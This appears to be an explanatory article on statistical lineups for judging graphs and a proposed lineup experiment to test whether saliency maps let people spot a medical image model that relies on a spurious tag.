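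The main advantage of a lineup over a conventional test is that viewers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. An analyst who notices two clusters in a plot and then tests the same data for two clusters will get a misleading p-value, because she would have tested for something else if something else had caught her eye. In a lineup, the null plots can also attract attention for any reason, so the 1 in 20 chance accounts for every feature a viewer might notice.

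Viewers must not have seen the real data. An analyst can test herself once if her software hides the position of the real plot, but on a second attempt she may recognise the real plot by a detail unrelated to the hypothesis. Wickham and colleagues recommend that the person showing the plots also not know which plot is real.

The result also depends on how the researcher makes the null plots. Shuffling works well when the null hypothesis is that two things are unrelated, but a histogram of a single variable has no equally obvious method. Buja and colleagues show a histogram of the tips left by 244 dining parties among null plots of data drawn from a bell curve. The real tips might stand out because people round them to whole dollars, so a viewer can pick the right plot without discovering anything interesting. Buja and colleagues therefore consider the viewer's explanation of their choice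 essential in such cases.

To check a fitted model, researchers usually simulate null data from the model itself. The idea is older than computer graphics. In 1954, a team tested a theory of how galaxies cluster by generating about 2,700 fictitious galaxies from printed tables of random numbers, plotting them by hand and comparing the plot with a photographic plate of the sky. It is less obvious what a null plot should be for saliency maps.

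### The Rorschach procedure

Buja and colleagues also describe a procedure they call the Rorschach, after the inkblot test, in which every plot is a null plot. The viewer looks at a series of plots and reports any structure she sees. Every such report is a false alarm, so the share of plots in which she reports structure is her false alarm rate for that kind of plot.

A viewer who knew that all the plots were random would have no reason to look carefully. Buja and colleagues therefore suggest leaving her unsure whether the real plot is included, for example by letting the software insert it with some known probability. Wickham and colleagues compare this to airport scanners, which sometimes show staff a picture of a bag with a gun in it to keep them alert.

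The Rorschach measures how often a person sees patterns that aren't there, but unlike the lineup, it doesn't hold that rate at a chosen level. It can also serve as training, because an analyst who looks at a few dozen null plots before the real one will have a better idea of what chance can produce.

### The visual p-value and an election

One viewer who picks the right plot provides only modest evidence, so researchers usually show a lineup to many people. Suppose that $K$ viewers choose independently among $m$ plots and that $x$ of them pick the real one. If the real plot were no different from the null plots, the probability of at least $x$ correct picks would be

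$$p = \sum_{i=x}^{K} \binom{K}{i} \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{i} \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{K-i}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $i$ viewers pick the real plot, and the sum is the visual p-value. (The papers from 2009 and 2010 print the inequality the wrong way round, as the probability of at most $x$ correct picks.)

Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, give an example from the 2012 US presidential election. The null hypothesis was that the result agreed with the final polls. Each plot showed a blue tower for Obama and a red tower for Romney, built from the states each had won, with each state's electoral votes setting its height. For the null plots, a computer simulated 19 elections by adding random errors to the state polling margins.

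When 72 people were asked which of the 20 plots was the most different, 12 picked the real plot and 60 picked a null plot. Guessing would produce 3.6 correct picks on average, and the formula gives a p-value of about 0.0002. But if everyone who didn't notice the real plot guessed at random, only about 12% noticed it.

The share of correct picks measures how reliably individual viewers spot the real plot, while a small p-value shows only that viewers pick it more often than chance would explain. With enough viewers, even a barely noticeable difference gives a small p-value, so a small p-value doesn't show that an individual viewer can be relied on to see the difference. The table shows how many correct picks are needed for a p-value of at most 0.05, and how likely a group is to reach that number if each viewer has a one in six chance of picking the real plot, as in the election example.

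| Viewers | Correct picks needed | Share of viewers | Chance of reaching this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 17% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 43% |
| 72 | 8 | 11% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | Over 99% |

The last column shows the power of the test, the probability that it detects a real difference. A group of 72 viewers will nearly always detect a difference that a single viewer usually misses. Using a group is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a pattern exists, but much less useful to an engineer who has to inspect a model alone.

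The example also shows how much the result depends on the null plots. A direct simulation from the same polls, without any viewers, gave a result as extreme as the real one 5.3% of the time, and a simulation from another set of poll averages showed no sign of a discrepancy. If the 72 viewers did notice a real difference, it may have come from a fault in one set of averages. The computer also seems to have drawn the errors separately for each state, but real polls can be wrong in the same direction in many states at once. Simulated elections without such shared errors would resemble each other too closely, so the real one would stand out more easily.

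### When viewers share the same plots

The calculation above assumes that viewers of a null lineup are equally likely to pick any plot and that they choose independently. Neither assumption holds if they all see the same 20 plots. One null plot may contain an odd outlier, and many viewers will pick it because of that. The real plot may also attract many viewers because of an accidental feature, even if the null hypothesis is true.

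Vanderplas and Hofmann (2019), in *Statistical Lineups for Bayesians*, showed each of two lineups containing only null plots to 14 people. The most popular plot got five picks in one lineup and 11 in the other. If those 11 people had picked the real plot in an ordinary lineup, their agreement would have counted as overwhelming evidence under the simple formula.

VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, corrected the calculation. In their model, each plot has its own probability of being the one a viewer picks. These probabilities vary at random from plot to plot and add up to 1. A number $\alpha$ describes how unequal they tend to be. If $\alpha$ is small, one or two plots attract most of the picks, and if it is large, viewers spread their picks more evenly. Averaging over all the possible probabilities for the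 real plot gives

$$p = \sum_{i=x}^{K} \binom{K}{i}\, \frac{B\big(i+\alpha,\; K-i+(m-1)\alpha\big)}{B\big(\alpha,\; (m-1)\alpha\big)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that does the averaging. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the result approaches that of the simple formula.

Researchers can estimate $\alpha$ by showing people lineups that contain only null plots, so the Rorschach idea also helps to calibrate the lineup. Vanderplas and Hofmann estimated $\alpha$ for eight earlier studies and recommend a value between 0.05 and 0.1 if no better estimate is available. At these values, viewers' choices are far from independent. If $\alpha$ is 0.07, two viewers of a lineup of 20 null plots pick the same plot with probability $(1+\alpha)/(1+20\alpha)$, or about 45%, compared with 5% if they choose independently and at random.

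The correction can therefore raise a p-value by several orders of magnitude. If five out of five viewers pick the real plot, the simple formula gives a p-value of 0.0000003, while the corrected one gives 0.007 for an $\alpha$ of 0.07. Vanderplas and Hofmann describe a lineup in which the real plot got more picks than any other but fewer than the null plots combined. The correction raised its p-value from less than one in a billion to 0.048.

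The election result is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level after the correction, if $\alpha$ is in the recommended range of 0.05 to 0.1. Majumder and colleagues had already allowed for some dependence in another way, and reported a p-value of 0.0077 instead of 0.0002. The correction raises it to between 0.09 and 0.10. The recommended range comes from other kinds of plot, so the right $\alpha$ for the election towers might be higher, but it would have to be about 1 for the p-value to fall just below 0.05.

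*Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2018) suggests reducing this problem by giving each viewer a different set of null plots, so that an unusual null plot misleads only the people who see it. All the viewers still see the same real plot, so an accidental feature of that plot can still attract all of them.

In one experiment that Majumder and colleagues analysed in 2014, 111 people looked for the same real plots of soybean genes among five different sets of null plots. One set made one of the real plots noticeably harder to find. The researchers also moved the real plots to five different positions in the lineup and found no significant effect of position.

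### Comparing lineups with standard tests

Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013), in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, compared lineups with the standard tests for regression models, which predict one quantity from others. They simulated the data, so they knew whether an effect was present and how large it was. The lineups had broadly comparable power to the standard tests, and higher power for large effects. Some individual viewers outperformed the standard test even on the hardest tasks.

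The higher power may be partly an artefact, because the researchers treated viewers as independent. When viewers share the same plots, this assumption makes small p-values too easy to reach, which increases both false alarms and detections of real effects.

The advantage was more convincing in an experiment with contaminated data, where the standard test's assumptions were violated and the lineups did much better. Majumder and colleagues see little reason to use a lineup where a suitable standard test exists, because recruiting viewers takes more work. Lineups are more valuable where no such test is available.

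These comparisons used specific questions. In two of the three experiments, viewers had to find the scatterplot with the steepest slope. This question suited the comparison because the standard test also measured the slope, but it told viewers which feature mattered. A general question, such as which plot is most different, is closer to the original purpose of the lineup, but it can lead viewers to choose a plot for an irrelevant reason. In the election lineup, one null plot was the only plot in which the red tower was slightly taller than the blue one, and a viewer could reasonably call it the most different. Asking for the biggest difference in height would have avoided this, but it would have tested a narrower hypothesis than the researchers intended.

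In *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories of graphical inference*, Hullman and Gelman (2021) object more generally to treating a look at a graph as a single statistical test. Even a simple scatterplot prompts judgments about clumps, skewness and trends, and the outcome of a lineup also depends on the viewer's eyesight and the design of the plot. The lineup's p-value can allow for this variety, but it doesn't show which feature people responded to. Viewers' explanations help identify that feature, if they can say what they saw.

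### Who does well at lineups

Crowds of online workers would be of little use if only trained statisticians could read lineups. In 2014, Majumder and colleagues tested whether reading them requires such training, using data from ten experiments with 2,321 online workers, mostly from the United States and India, and 1,911 lineups.

Education, age and country were all related to performance, but only weakly. For a young American woman facing a lineup of average difficulty, the estimated chance of picking the real plot was 33.6% with a high school education or less and 37.7% with a graduate degree. Differences between age groups or countries were at most about five percentage points, and men and women did equally well. The difficulty of the lineup mattered far more than any of these traits.

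Individual skill varied much more than these group averages suggest. In an experiment on comparing two groups of data, a typical viewer would, according to the fitted model, pick the real plot 45% of the time on first seeing a lineup of average difficulty, compared with 66% for a viewer one standard deviation better than average and 25% for a viewer one standard deviation worse. Skill varied by a similar amount in a second experiment but hardly at all in a third. Choosing viewers by their results on practice lineups would therefore probably work better than choosing them by education.

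Practice helped less than the researchers had hoped. They followed people through ten lineups in three experiments. Viewers became faster in all three, but their accuracy improved in only one, and only slightly. Researchers can therefore recruit viewers without much training, but lineups may not be a good way to teach people to read graphs.

### Finding flaws in regression models

Li and colleagues used lineups to study how well people find flaws in statistical models. In a regression model, a residual is the difference between a data point's actual value and the model's prediction. If the model is sound, a plot of the residuals against the predictions looks like a shapeless band. A curve in the band means the model has missed a curved relationship in the data. A band that widens or narrows means the model's errors are larger for some predictions than for others, although the standard model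 assumes their spread is constant.

The researchers simulated data with both kinds of flaw, at many levels of strength. For the null plots, they generated random noise, fitted the same regression to it and rescaled the residuals to match the real ones. They recruited 443 people online, who made 7,974 judgments on 1,152 lineups. People could choose more than one plot, or none if they saw no difference. The researchers counted an empty answer as if the viewer had chosen all 20 plots.

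They compared the viewers' verdicts with standard tests designed for each flaw. The table shows how often each method found a significant departure from a sound model. It covers lineups with evenly spread predictions, and 11 people judged each lineup.

| Planted flaw | Standard test | Viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed curve | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

All of these models had a planted flaw, so the figures are hit rates. The viewers found only one flaw that the standard test missed, and the test missed it narrowly.

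Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that the viewers' verdicts are more useful, because standard tests reject models for flaws too small to matter in practice. When a model missed a curve, the standard test began to reject it at a curve strength of about 2 on their logarithmic scale and the viewers at about 3.25, so viewers needed a departure roughly three and a half times as large. The researchers judged from example plots that a curve became a problem at a strength of about 3 to 3.5.

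This argument is partly circular. If someone judges by eye when a flaw becomes serious, it is unsurprising that other viewers agree. The researchers note that further work is needed to determine how large a departure is too large. In some settings, a flaw that nobody can see may still do a lot of harm.

The low hit rates also depend on how the test was designed, so they don't show a fixed limit of human vision. The appendix to *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* reports that the power of the lineups rose with the number of viewers, with each additional viewer adding less. With more than 11 people per lineup, the gap in the table would probably have been smaller. The researchers also used a p-value corrected for dependence, which requires more agreement among viewers than the simple formula.

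Making the standard tests stricter did not make them match the viewers' decisions. As the researchers lowered the threshold for significance, the tests rejected fewer models, but they began to accept models that viewers had rejected. The two methods therefore seem to differ in both what they respond to and how sensitive they are.

Viewers had a clear advantage over the tests because they used the same procedure in every case and didn't need to know which flaw to look for. The test for missed curves and the test for uneven spread were each poor at detecting the other flaw. With its usual setting, the curve test also did badly on the most complicated curve, which had many bends. Viewers did have some quirks, however, such as noticing a band that was narrow on the left slightly more often than its mirror image.

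*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* recommends that analysts always view a residual plot in a lineup instead of on its own. Software makes this easy, and an analyst who can't find her own plot among 19 null plots has good reason not to trust a pattern she would have seen in it alone. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) describes a similar principle behind both lineups and graphs that display uncertainty: a statistically significant pattern should also be visible. The results for residual plots show that a conventional plot can fall far short of that standard.

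### Replacing the viewers with software

Li and colleagues expect that a computer vision model will eventually replace people in reading residual plots, because recruiting people for every plot is slow and expensive. A model trained to predict which plots people pick can estimate whether a flaw is visible, but one trained to recognise the planted flaws may detect traces that no person would notice, as the classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained on heatmaps apparently did.

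Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried a simpler approach, which measures the distance between two plots. One of their measures lays a grid over each scatterplot and counts the points in every cell. The squared distance between plots $X$ and $Y$ is

$$d^2(X,Y) = \sum_{i,j} \big(C_{X,ij} - C_{Y,ij}\big)^2$$

where $C_{X,ij}$ is the number of points of plot $X$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid. A computer can then compare the real plot's average distance from the null plots with the null plots' average distances from one another. This is close to the anomaly score that Denain and Steinhardt used for explanations of image models. If the real plot is much further from the null plots than they are from each other, the lineup should be easy.

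The measure was a fairly good rough guide to what people would pick, but it was sensitive to the size of the grid cells. The design of the plot and the wording of the question also changed what viewers paid attention to, so the researchers developed separate measures for boxplots, regression lines and coloured groups. Such measures can help a researcher choose null plots and decide how many viewers to recruit. They are less suitable for replacing viewers, because someone has to decide in advance which differences count, a decision the lineup was meant to make unnecessary.

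### Measuring viewers' false alarms

In a standard lineup, every viewer sees one real plot among null plots and has to pick a plot. The results show how often people find the real plot, but not how often they would report a difference if there were none. Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, argue that researchers should treat lineups as a task for signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates a viewer's ability to see a difference from their willingness to report one.

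The theory assumes that each display gives the viewer an impression of some strength, which varies randomly and tends to be stronger when a difference is present. The viewer reports a difference if the impression exceeds a personal threshold. If both kinds of impression follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the curves is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

Here $h$ is the hit rate, $f$ is the false alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that the viewer can't tell the two situations apart. The threshold is

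$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(h) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right)$$

which is positive for cautious viewers and negative for those who report differences readily.

Long and Kay applied this to an earlier experiment on colour scales by Reda and Szafir, in which 59 people each judged 96 lineups of four coloured plots, for a total of 5,664 judgments. Half of the lineups contained one plot from a different source. In the other half, all four plots came from the same source, and the right answer was no discernible difference. One participant reported a difference in 36 of the 48 lineups that contained one and in 15 of the 48 that didn't. The hit rate is 75% and the false alarm rate 31%, which gives a $d'$ of 1.16 and a threshold of −0.09, close to neutral.

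Two other participants had similar sensitivity for most of the colour scales, but one was much more willing than the other to report a difference. Hit rates alone would have made the more cautious participant look less sensitive. The analysis also showed that people were most sensitive to differences with a rainbow colour scale and least with shades of blue, and that the rainbow scale didn't cause more false discoveries.

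Long and Kay recommend four changes to standard lineups:

- Viewers should be able to answer that they see no difference.
- Some lineups should contain no odd plot.
- Viewers should receive rewards that encourage good decisions.
- Researchers should ask how confident viewers are.

Li and colleagues had already made the first two changes in their residual study. Viewers could leave the answer blank, and 36 of the lineups contained no flaw. But the researchers used the 720 judgments on those lineups to estimate $\alpha$, not each viewer's false alarm rate.

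Long and Kay's scoring counts a hit whenever a viewer reports a difference in a lineup that contains one, even if the viewer picks the wrong plot. This is a weakness because someone who mistakes an ordinary plot for the odd one has not detected the real difference. Counting only correct picks as hits would avoid this, but it would require a different formula, because a viewer who guesses among four plots is right a quarter of the time.

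## Designing a lineup test for visual explanations

No published study seems to have tested saliency maps or feature visualizations with a true lineup, in which viewers look for one model's picture among pictures from null models. The design below is therefore an untested proposal based on research on lineups and on explanations.

A few experiments come close to a lineup test. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed people a grid of nine pictures and compared their interface to a lineup, but all nine showed the same saliency map with different display settings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students saw gradient maps from three differently trained models side by side and chose the most comprehensible, a choice with no right answer. *HIVE* used a task with a right answer, in which participants saw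 explanations for four possible labels of the same image and picked the label they thought was correct. In one example they were right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But all four explanations came from one model, so the task can't show whether people can tell a flawed model from a sound one.

### Choosing the null pictures

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photos, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many explanation methods produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. The paper recommends also running each method on null models, which keep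 the network's architecture but lack the mechanism that the explanation is supposed to reveal.

One of its experiments shows how much the comparison matters. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activations of BERT, a language model. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

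To test an explanation formally, one chooses a number $T$ that measures how well it fits the model and computes the same number for $B$ null models. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models with } T_{\text{null}} \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the value for the real model. With 19 null models the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A lineup with 19 null panels and one viewer has the same limit because it is the same kind of test, with the viewer's judgement in place of $T$. The paper excludes studies of what people understand from its framework, so using its argument for viewers is an extension. But Leavitt and Morcos made a similar complaint about people. They criticised saliency research for lacking clear null hypotheses, and warned that looking at pictures can become a Rorschach test that reinforces a researcher's biases.

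The choice of null pictures determines which question a lineup answers:

| Source of the null pictures | Question | New training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with random weights | Does the picture depend on training? | No |
| Models trained on shuffled labels | Does it depend on the real labels? | Yes |
| Sound models retrained without the cue | Does the flaw show? | Yes |
| The same model's maps for other images | Does the map fit its image? | No |

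Random weights are the easiest to produce. In their 2018 randomisation tests, Adebayo and colleagues concluded that "naive visual inspection" does not distinguish networks with similar structures but very different weights. They relied on their own impression of the maps, and a lineup would measure whether viewers can tell them apart. But the result may depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that such comparisons need to eliminate confounding factors, and describes constructed tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well.

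Shuffled labels are a stricter comparison because the null models have also been trained. Neither comparison is much help in detecting flaws, though, because a model that relies on a hospital tag has still learned from the real labels. Its map could stand out from both kinds of null picture as clearly as a sound model's map.

Swapping maps between X-rays is also a weak test. Viewers would see the same X-ray 20 times, once with its own map and 19 times with maps the model produced for other X-rays. An edge detector would pass easily because its outlines match the image, so we would learn nothing about the model from success. Failure would be more informative, because knee X-rays all look rather alike, and if viewers can't match a coarse Grad-CAM map to its X-ray, the map probably contains little about that patient.

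That leaves sound retrained models as the right comparison for finding flaws. Researchers can make them by removing every tag from the training images or by spreading the tags evenly over knees with and without arthritis. Spreading the tags seems better, because a model that has never seen a tag may react to one as an unfamiliar object, and viewers might notice this reaction instead of the flaw. In either case, researchers should check how often adding the tag changes each model's answers. The cut-offs from the 2022 study of spurious cues would work for this check.

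The same comparison works for feature visualizations. Each panel would show the image that one model produces for "arthritis". The search for each image should start from different random noise, so that the null panels include variation from the search itself.

### One flawed model among twenty

Suppose that each panel shows the same tagged knee X-ray with a saliency map for "arthritis". One map comes from a flawed model and 19 come from sound retrained ones. Thirty blinded participants each pick the panel that differs most from the others. If the flawed model's map were no different from the rest, 1.5 people would pick it on average. Assuming that participants choose independently, the visual p-value for five correct picks is

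$$p = \sum_{i=5}^{30} \binom{30}{i}\, 0.05^{i}\, 0.95^{30-i} \approx 0.016$$

Four correct picks would give 0.061, so five is the smallest number that counts as significant at the usual 0.05 level.

If each participant has a 20% chance of picking the flawed model, the group will reach five correct picks about 74% of the time, even though about four in five participants pick the wrong one. Some of the correct picks are lucky guesses. If everyone who doesn't notice the flaw guesses at random, only about 16% of participants notice it.

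Treating the picks as independent is a strong assumption if all 30 people see the same 20 panels. With the correction for shared panels, and $\alpha$ set to 0.07 as before, the p-value for five correct picks rises from 0.016 to about 0.10, and a significant result needs 12 correct picks instead of five. The table shows how often a group of 30 would reach each number.

| Chance that a participant picks the flawed model | At least 5 picks | At least 12 picks |
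|---|---|---|
| 5% (guessing) | 1.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 74% | 1% |
| 30% | 97% | 16% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The right value of $\alpha$ for saliency maps is unknown, so researchers would have to estimate it first.

The p-value formula for null models helps explain why the correction is so large. If the flawed model's panel gets more picks than any other, the p-value is 1/20, whether it gets six picks or all 30. Training involves chance, so even if the tag had no effect on the maps, this model would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the oddest one. Researchers can lower the chance of an accidental result by training more models, but not by recruiting more people. If they repeat the test with another flawed model and 19 new sound ones, the chance that the flawed panel comes first both times by accident is 1 in 400.

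A good experiment would therefore train a pool of models, perhaps 10 flawed and 100 sound, and draw a different set of panels for each participant. This is realistic at least for small networks, since Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 models for each cue they tested. For a large medical model, training the pool could cost far more than paying the participants.

### Hit rates and false alarms in lineups

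Researchers should report the share of correct picks along with the p-value, but 30 participants are too few to estimate that share precisely. If six of them pick the flawed model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%. With 200 participants and the same share, it would run from 15% to 26%.

Some lineups should contain 20 sound models, as in the Rorschach procedure of Buja and colleagues, to measure false alarms. Participants should also be able to answer that no panel stands out. If anything, this option makes the p-value slightly too large, because people who choose it can't pick the flawed model by luck.

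The two kinds of lineup together give the sensitivity $d'$. If people report a difference in 50% of the lineups with a flawed model and in 20% of the all-sound lineups, then $d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \Phi^{-1}(0.2) = 0 - (-0.84) = 0.84$. If another group sees the same lineups without maps and reports a difference in 30% and 20% of them, respectively, its $d'$ is 0.32, so the maps raised sensitivity by about 0.5. Wrong picks count as hits here, so $d'$ doesn't replace the share of correct picks.

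Researchers need many lineups per person to estimate each person's $d'$, and judging 20 panels each time would soon become tiring. The colour scale experiment that Long and Kay reanalysed used only four panels per lineup so that each participant could judge more lineups. A study of saliency maps could use lineups of 20 for the p-value and shorter ones for each person's hit and false alarm rates. A false alarm rate of 0% or a hit rate of 100% makes $d'$ infinite, so the study would need to apply a small correction to such rates, as Long and Kay did.

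### Controls

Viewers might find the flawed model without using the maps. If panels show each model's score for "arthritis", the flawed model could stand out because its score on tagged X-rays is unusually high. A separate group should therefore see the same lineups without maps. Random assignment is better than showing everyone the plain version first, because people may do better with the maps just from having already studied the X-rays.

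Half of the lineups should use X-rays with the tag and half X-rays without it, because the engineer may not have a tagged X-ray to examine.

Participants should also describe the difference they see. Researchers already do this with lineups of ordinary graphs. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) points out that lineups, unlike conventional tests, can show what led each viewer to their choice.

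With saliency maps, the descriptions matter even more. Like the classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained, a viewer might recognise the flawed model by a side effect, such as a slightly grainier map. The pick would be correct, but the engineer couldn't learn from it that her model uses a tag. The most useful figure is therefore the share of people who both pick the flawed model and mention the tag.

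*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses a control to examine the task that Zimmermann and colleagues used to test whether people understand a unit in a network. The control replaces the images that strongly activate the unit with images that contain little or no information about it. If the task measures only understanding, accuracy should then fall to 50%. A lineup could include a similar control by scrambling the positions of the highlights in every map but keeping their brightness and texture. If people still pick the flawed model as often as before, they are not responding to where the highlights are.

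A release decision should be a separate question about a single model, and it should come before the lineups. Otherwise, participants who have just compared 20 maps will know that something may be wrong. Together, these controls can help to show where detection fails:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People rarely pick the flawed model, even on tagged X-rays | The maps don't show the flaw clearly enough |
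| People pick it on tagged X-rays only | Detection depends on opening the right image |
| People pick it just as often without maps | The model's outputs reveal the flaw |
| People pick it but don't mention the tag | They see a difference without understanding it |
| People mention the tag but would release the model | They tolerate the flaw, or don't recognise it as one |

The explanation in the last row may not always apply, because a person may notice the tag only in the lineup, after making the release decision. Asking for reasons along with the release decision would help show whether the person had already noticed the tag.

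### Keeping the display the same

All 20 panels need the same style of display, since people judge the same saliency map differently depending on how it is drawn. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 90 people and Grad-CAM maps of ordinary photos. Each participant saw only heatmaps, only contour lines or only masks, which hide everything below some threshold. In each of 60 trials, they saw one map drawn with nine settings and selected every version that captured the object in the photo well.

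Averaged over all maps, the type of display had no significant effect, but it changed how strongly people responded to a better map. Zhao and colleagues measured the fit between map and object on a scale from 0 to 1, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. According to their statistical model, an improvement of 0.2 led people to accept about 1.7 more of the nine contour pictures and 1.6 more heatmaps, but only 0.9 more masks. People who see a heatmap can disregard its fainter regions, while a mask shows everything above the threshold as equally important.

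People were also more forgiving of maps that extended past the object than of maps that covered too little of it. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions in the first case and 2.4 in the second. This tolerance was greater for heatmaps and contours than for masks. It could make spurious cues harder to find, because people might accept a map that covers both the knee joint and a nearby tag. However, the participants were judging how well maps fit objects, not looking for flaws.

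The evidence on colour is less clear. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people judged whether an AI's predictions were correct, using heatmaps in three colour schemes. Their accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, but their average confidence was 73%. The reported averages correspond to a hit rate of 69.6%, which would look respectable on its own, and a false alarm rate of 66.8%, so $d'$ was only about 0.08.

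Labarta and colleagues report that colour did not affect performance, but their tests compare the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment with the other 377, rather than comparing colour schemes. Colour may have affected how people experienced the task, since participants with impairments found it less efficient than the others, and this gap was about twice as large with Cividis, a scheme designed for people with colour vision deficiency, as with a common blue, white and red scheme. Accuracy was so close to chance that the study could hardly have shown whether colour affects detection. Still, it suggests researchers should use one colour scheme throughout, try it out on people with different eyesight, and not assume that an accessible design will work as intended.

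Researchers also need to decide how to scale the maps' brightness. If all 20 maps share one scale, a model with unusually large gradients will stand out even if it doesn't use the tag. Giving each map its own scale removes this difference, but it also removes any real information in the map's overall strength. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to a fixed range and acknowledged that this might hide peculiarities of some methods. Separate scales seem safer for a lineup about which parts of an image a model uses. Researchers should settle on the scaling before they see any results.

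### Is a lineup too easy?

A lineup shows viewers 19 examples of what sound models look like, while the engineer has only her own model. Success in a lineup therefore doesn't mean she would notice the flaw without those examples. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues showed people one picture at a time in early experiments, the answers varied a lot and depended heavily on the order of the pictures, so the researchers switched to a grid.

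But a lineup is also demanding, because the flawed model has to stand out more than every one of the 19 others. Signal detection theory makes it possible to compare the two situations. As Long and Kay note, one can treat a standard lineup as a forced choice between a panel with a signal and several panels without one. If viewers always pick the panel that gives them the strongest impression of being different, and $d'$ now measures their sensitivity to a single panel, the chance of a correct pick among 20 is

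$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x - d')\, \Phi(x)^{19}\, dx$$

Here $\phi(x - d')$ is the probability density for the flawed panel giving an impression of strength $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{19}$ is the probability that all 19 sound panels give a weaker one. A $d'$ of about 0.9 gives a 20% chance of a correct pick. Someone with the same sensitivity who judged models one at a time, with no bias toward either answer, would catch about 67% of flawed models and wrongly flag about 33% of sound ones.

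So a 20% share of correct picks is better than it sounds, but still not good enough for an audit. If one model in ten were flawed, only about 19% of this person's flags would be correct. The real figure for models judged singly would probably be lower, because the calculation assumes that people detect flaws just as well without other panels for comparison. Researchers could check this by showing some participants one model at a time, though this extra test is hardly worth running for a method that fails even in the lineup.

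### Harmless differences between models

Viewers may also pick a model because of differences unrelated to the flaw. Saliency maps can change from one training run to the next because the initial weights and the order of the training images differ, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* notes. If the researchers train all the models in the same way, an oddity caused by this variation is as likely to appear in any sound panel as in the flawed one.

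This works less well if the flawed model differs from the others in some systematic way besides the tag, such as having trained for longer or on more images. Every flawed model in the pool would then share that irrelevant difference, and repeating the test would not reveal the mistake. Asking viewers what they noticed gives some protection, and so do the lineups with untagged X-rays. If people recognise the flawed model equally well with and without the tag in view, the researchers should find out why before crediting the maps with revealing the flaw.

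People may also miss a flaw that appears only as a pattern across images. In the study by Im and colleagues, participants who had maps throughout mostly described reading each image's map separately. Only about 6% of them mentioned comparing similar examples, against 39% of those who had seen maps only in training. The researchers suspect that this habit partly explains why people missed simple patterns. A lineup with one X-ray per panel encourages the same habit. Putting several X-rays in each panel would avoid this, but with 20 panels people would have to look at a great many maps, so a lineup of four or five models might be more practical.

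### Lineups and planted-flaw studies

The most serious practical limitation is that an engineer doing a real audit rarely has sound copies of the model. To train them, she would have to remove the tag or spread it evenly over the labels, and she can do that only if she already suspects the tag. Copies retrained on the same X-rays would probably all use the tag, so none would stand out. A model from another hospital might not use it, but would also differ in many other ways.

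*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several kinds of null model take little compute and need no retraining. This is true of random weights and swapped inputs, but the engineer can't answer their question with them. A lineup is therefore mainly useful for testing explanation methods in the laboratory, where researchers know which models are flawed.

A lineup with sound retrained models is therefore also a kind of planted-flaw study, and it shares one of the main weaknesses of such studies: planted cues may be easier to see than real ones. Researchers could plant cues of different strengths and report how strong a cue has to be before people notice it, much as Li and colleagues did with curves in residual plots.

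Many existing planted-flaw studies have the important advantage of asking people to judge one model and decide what to do with it, which is close to the engineer's task. But the husky experiments had no sound model, some other studies tested only people who saw explanations, and most used one or two networks per condition. With so few networks, a difference in ratings may come from a quirk of one network rather than the planted flaw. Including nineteen sound models in every lineup makes this much less likely.

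Lineups could also explain some earlier failures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, describes an experiment with networks trained on captioned photos. The researchers first estimated how much each network relied on the photo and how much on the caption. Fifty online workers then used SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps to judge which mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

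This result doesn't show whether the maps lacked the information or people misread them. Researchers could find out by placing the map of a network that relies on captions among maps of networks that rely on photos, and asking people to pick it out. If nobody can, better instructions for reading the maps are unlikely to help. If people find it easily but still can't say what the network relies on, the information is visible but hard to interpret. It would then be worth running a study in which participants each judge whether a single model should be released, with only some of them trained to read the maps.
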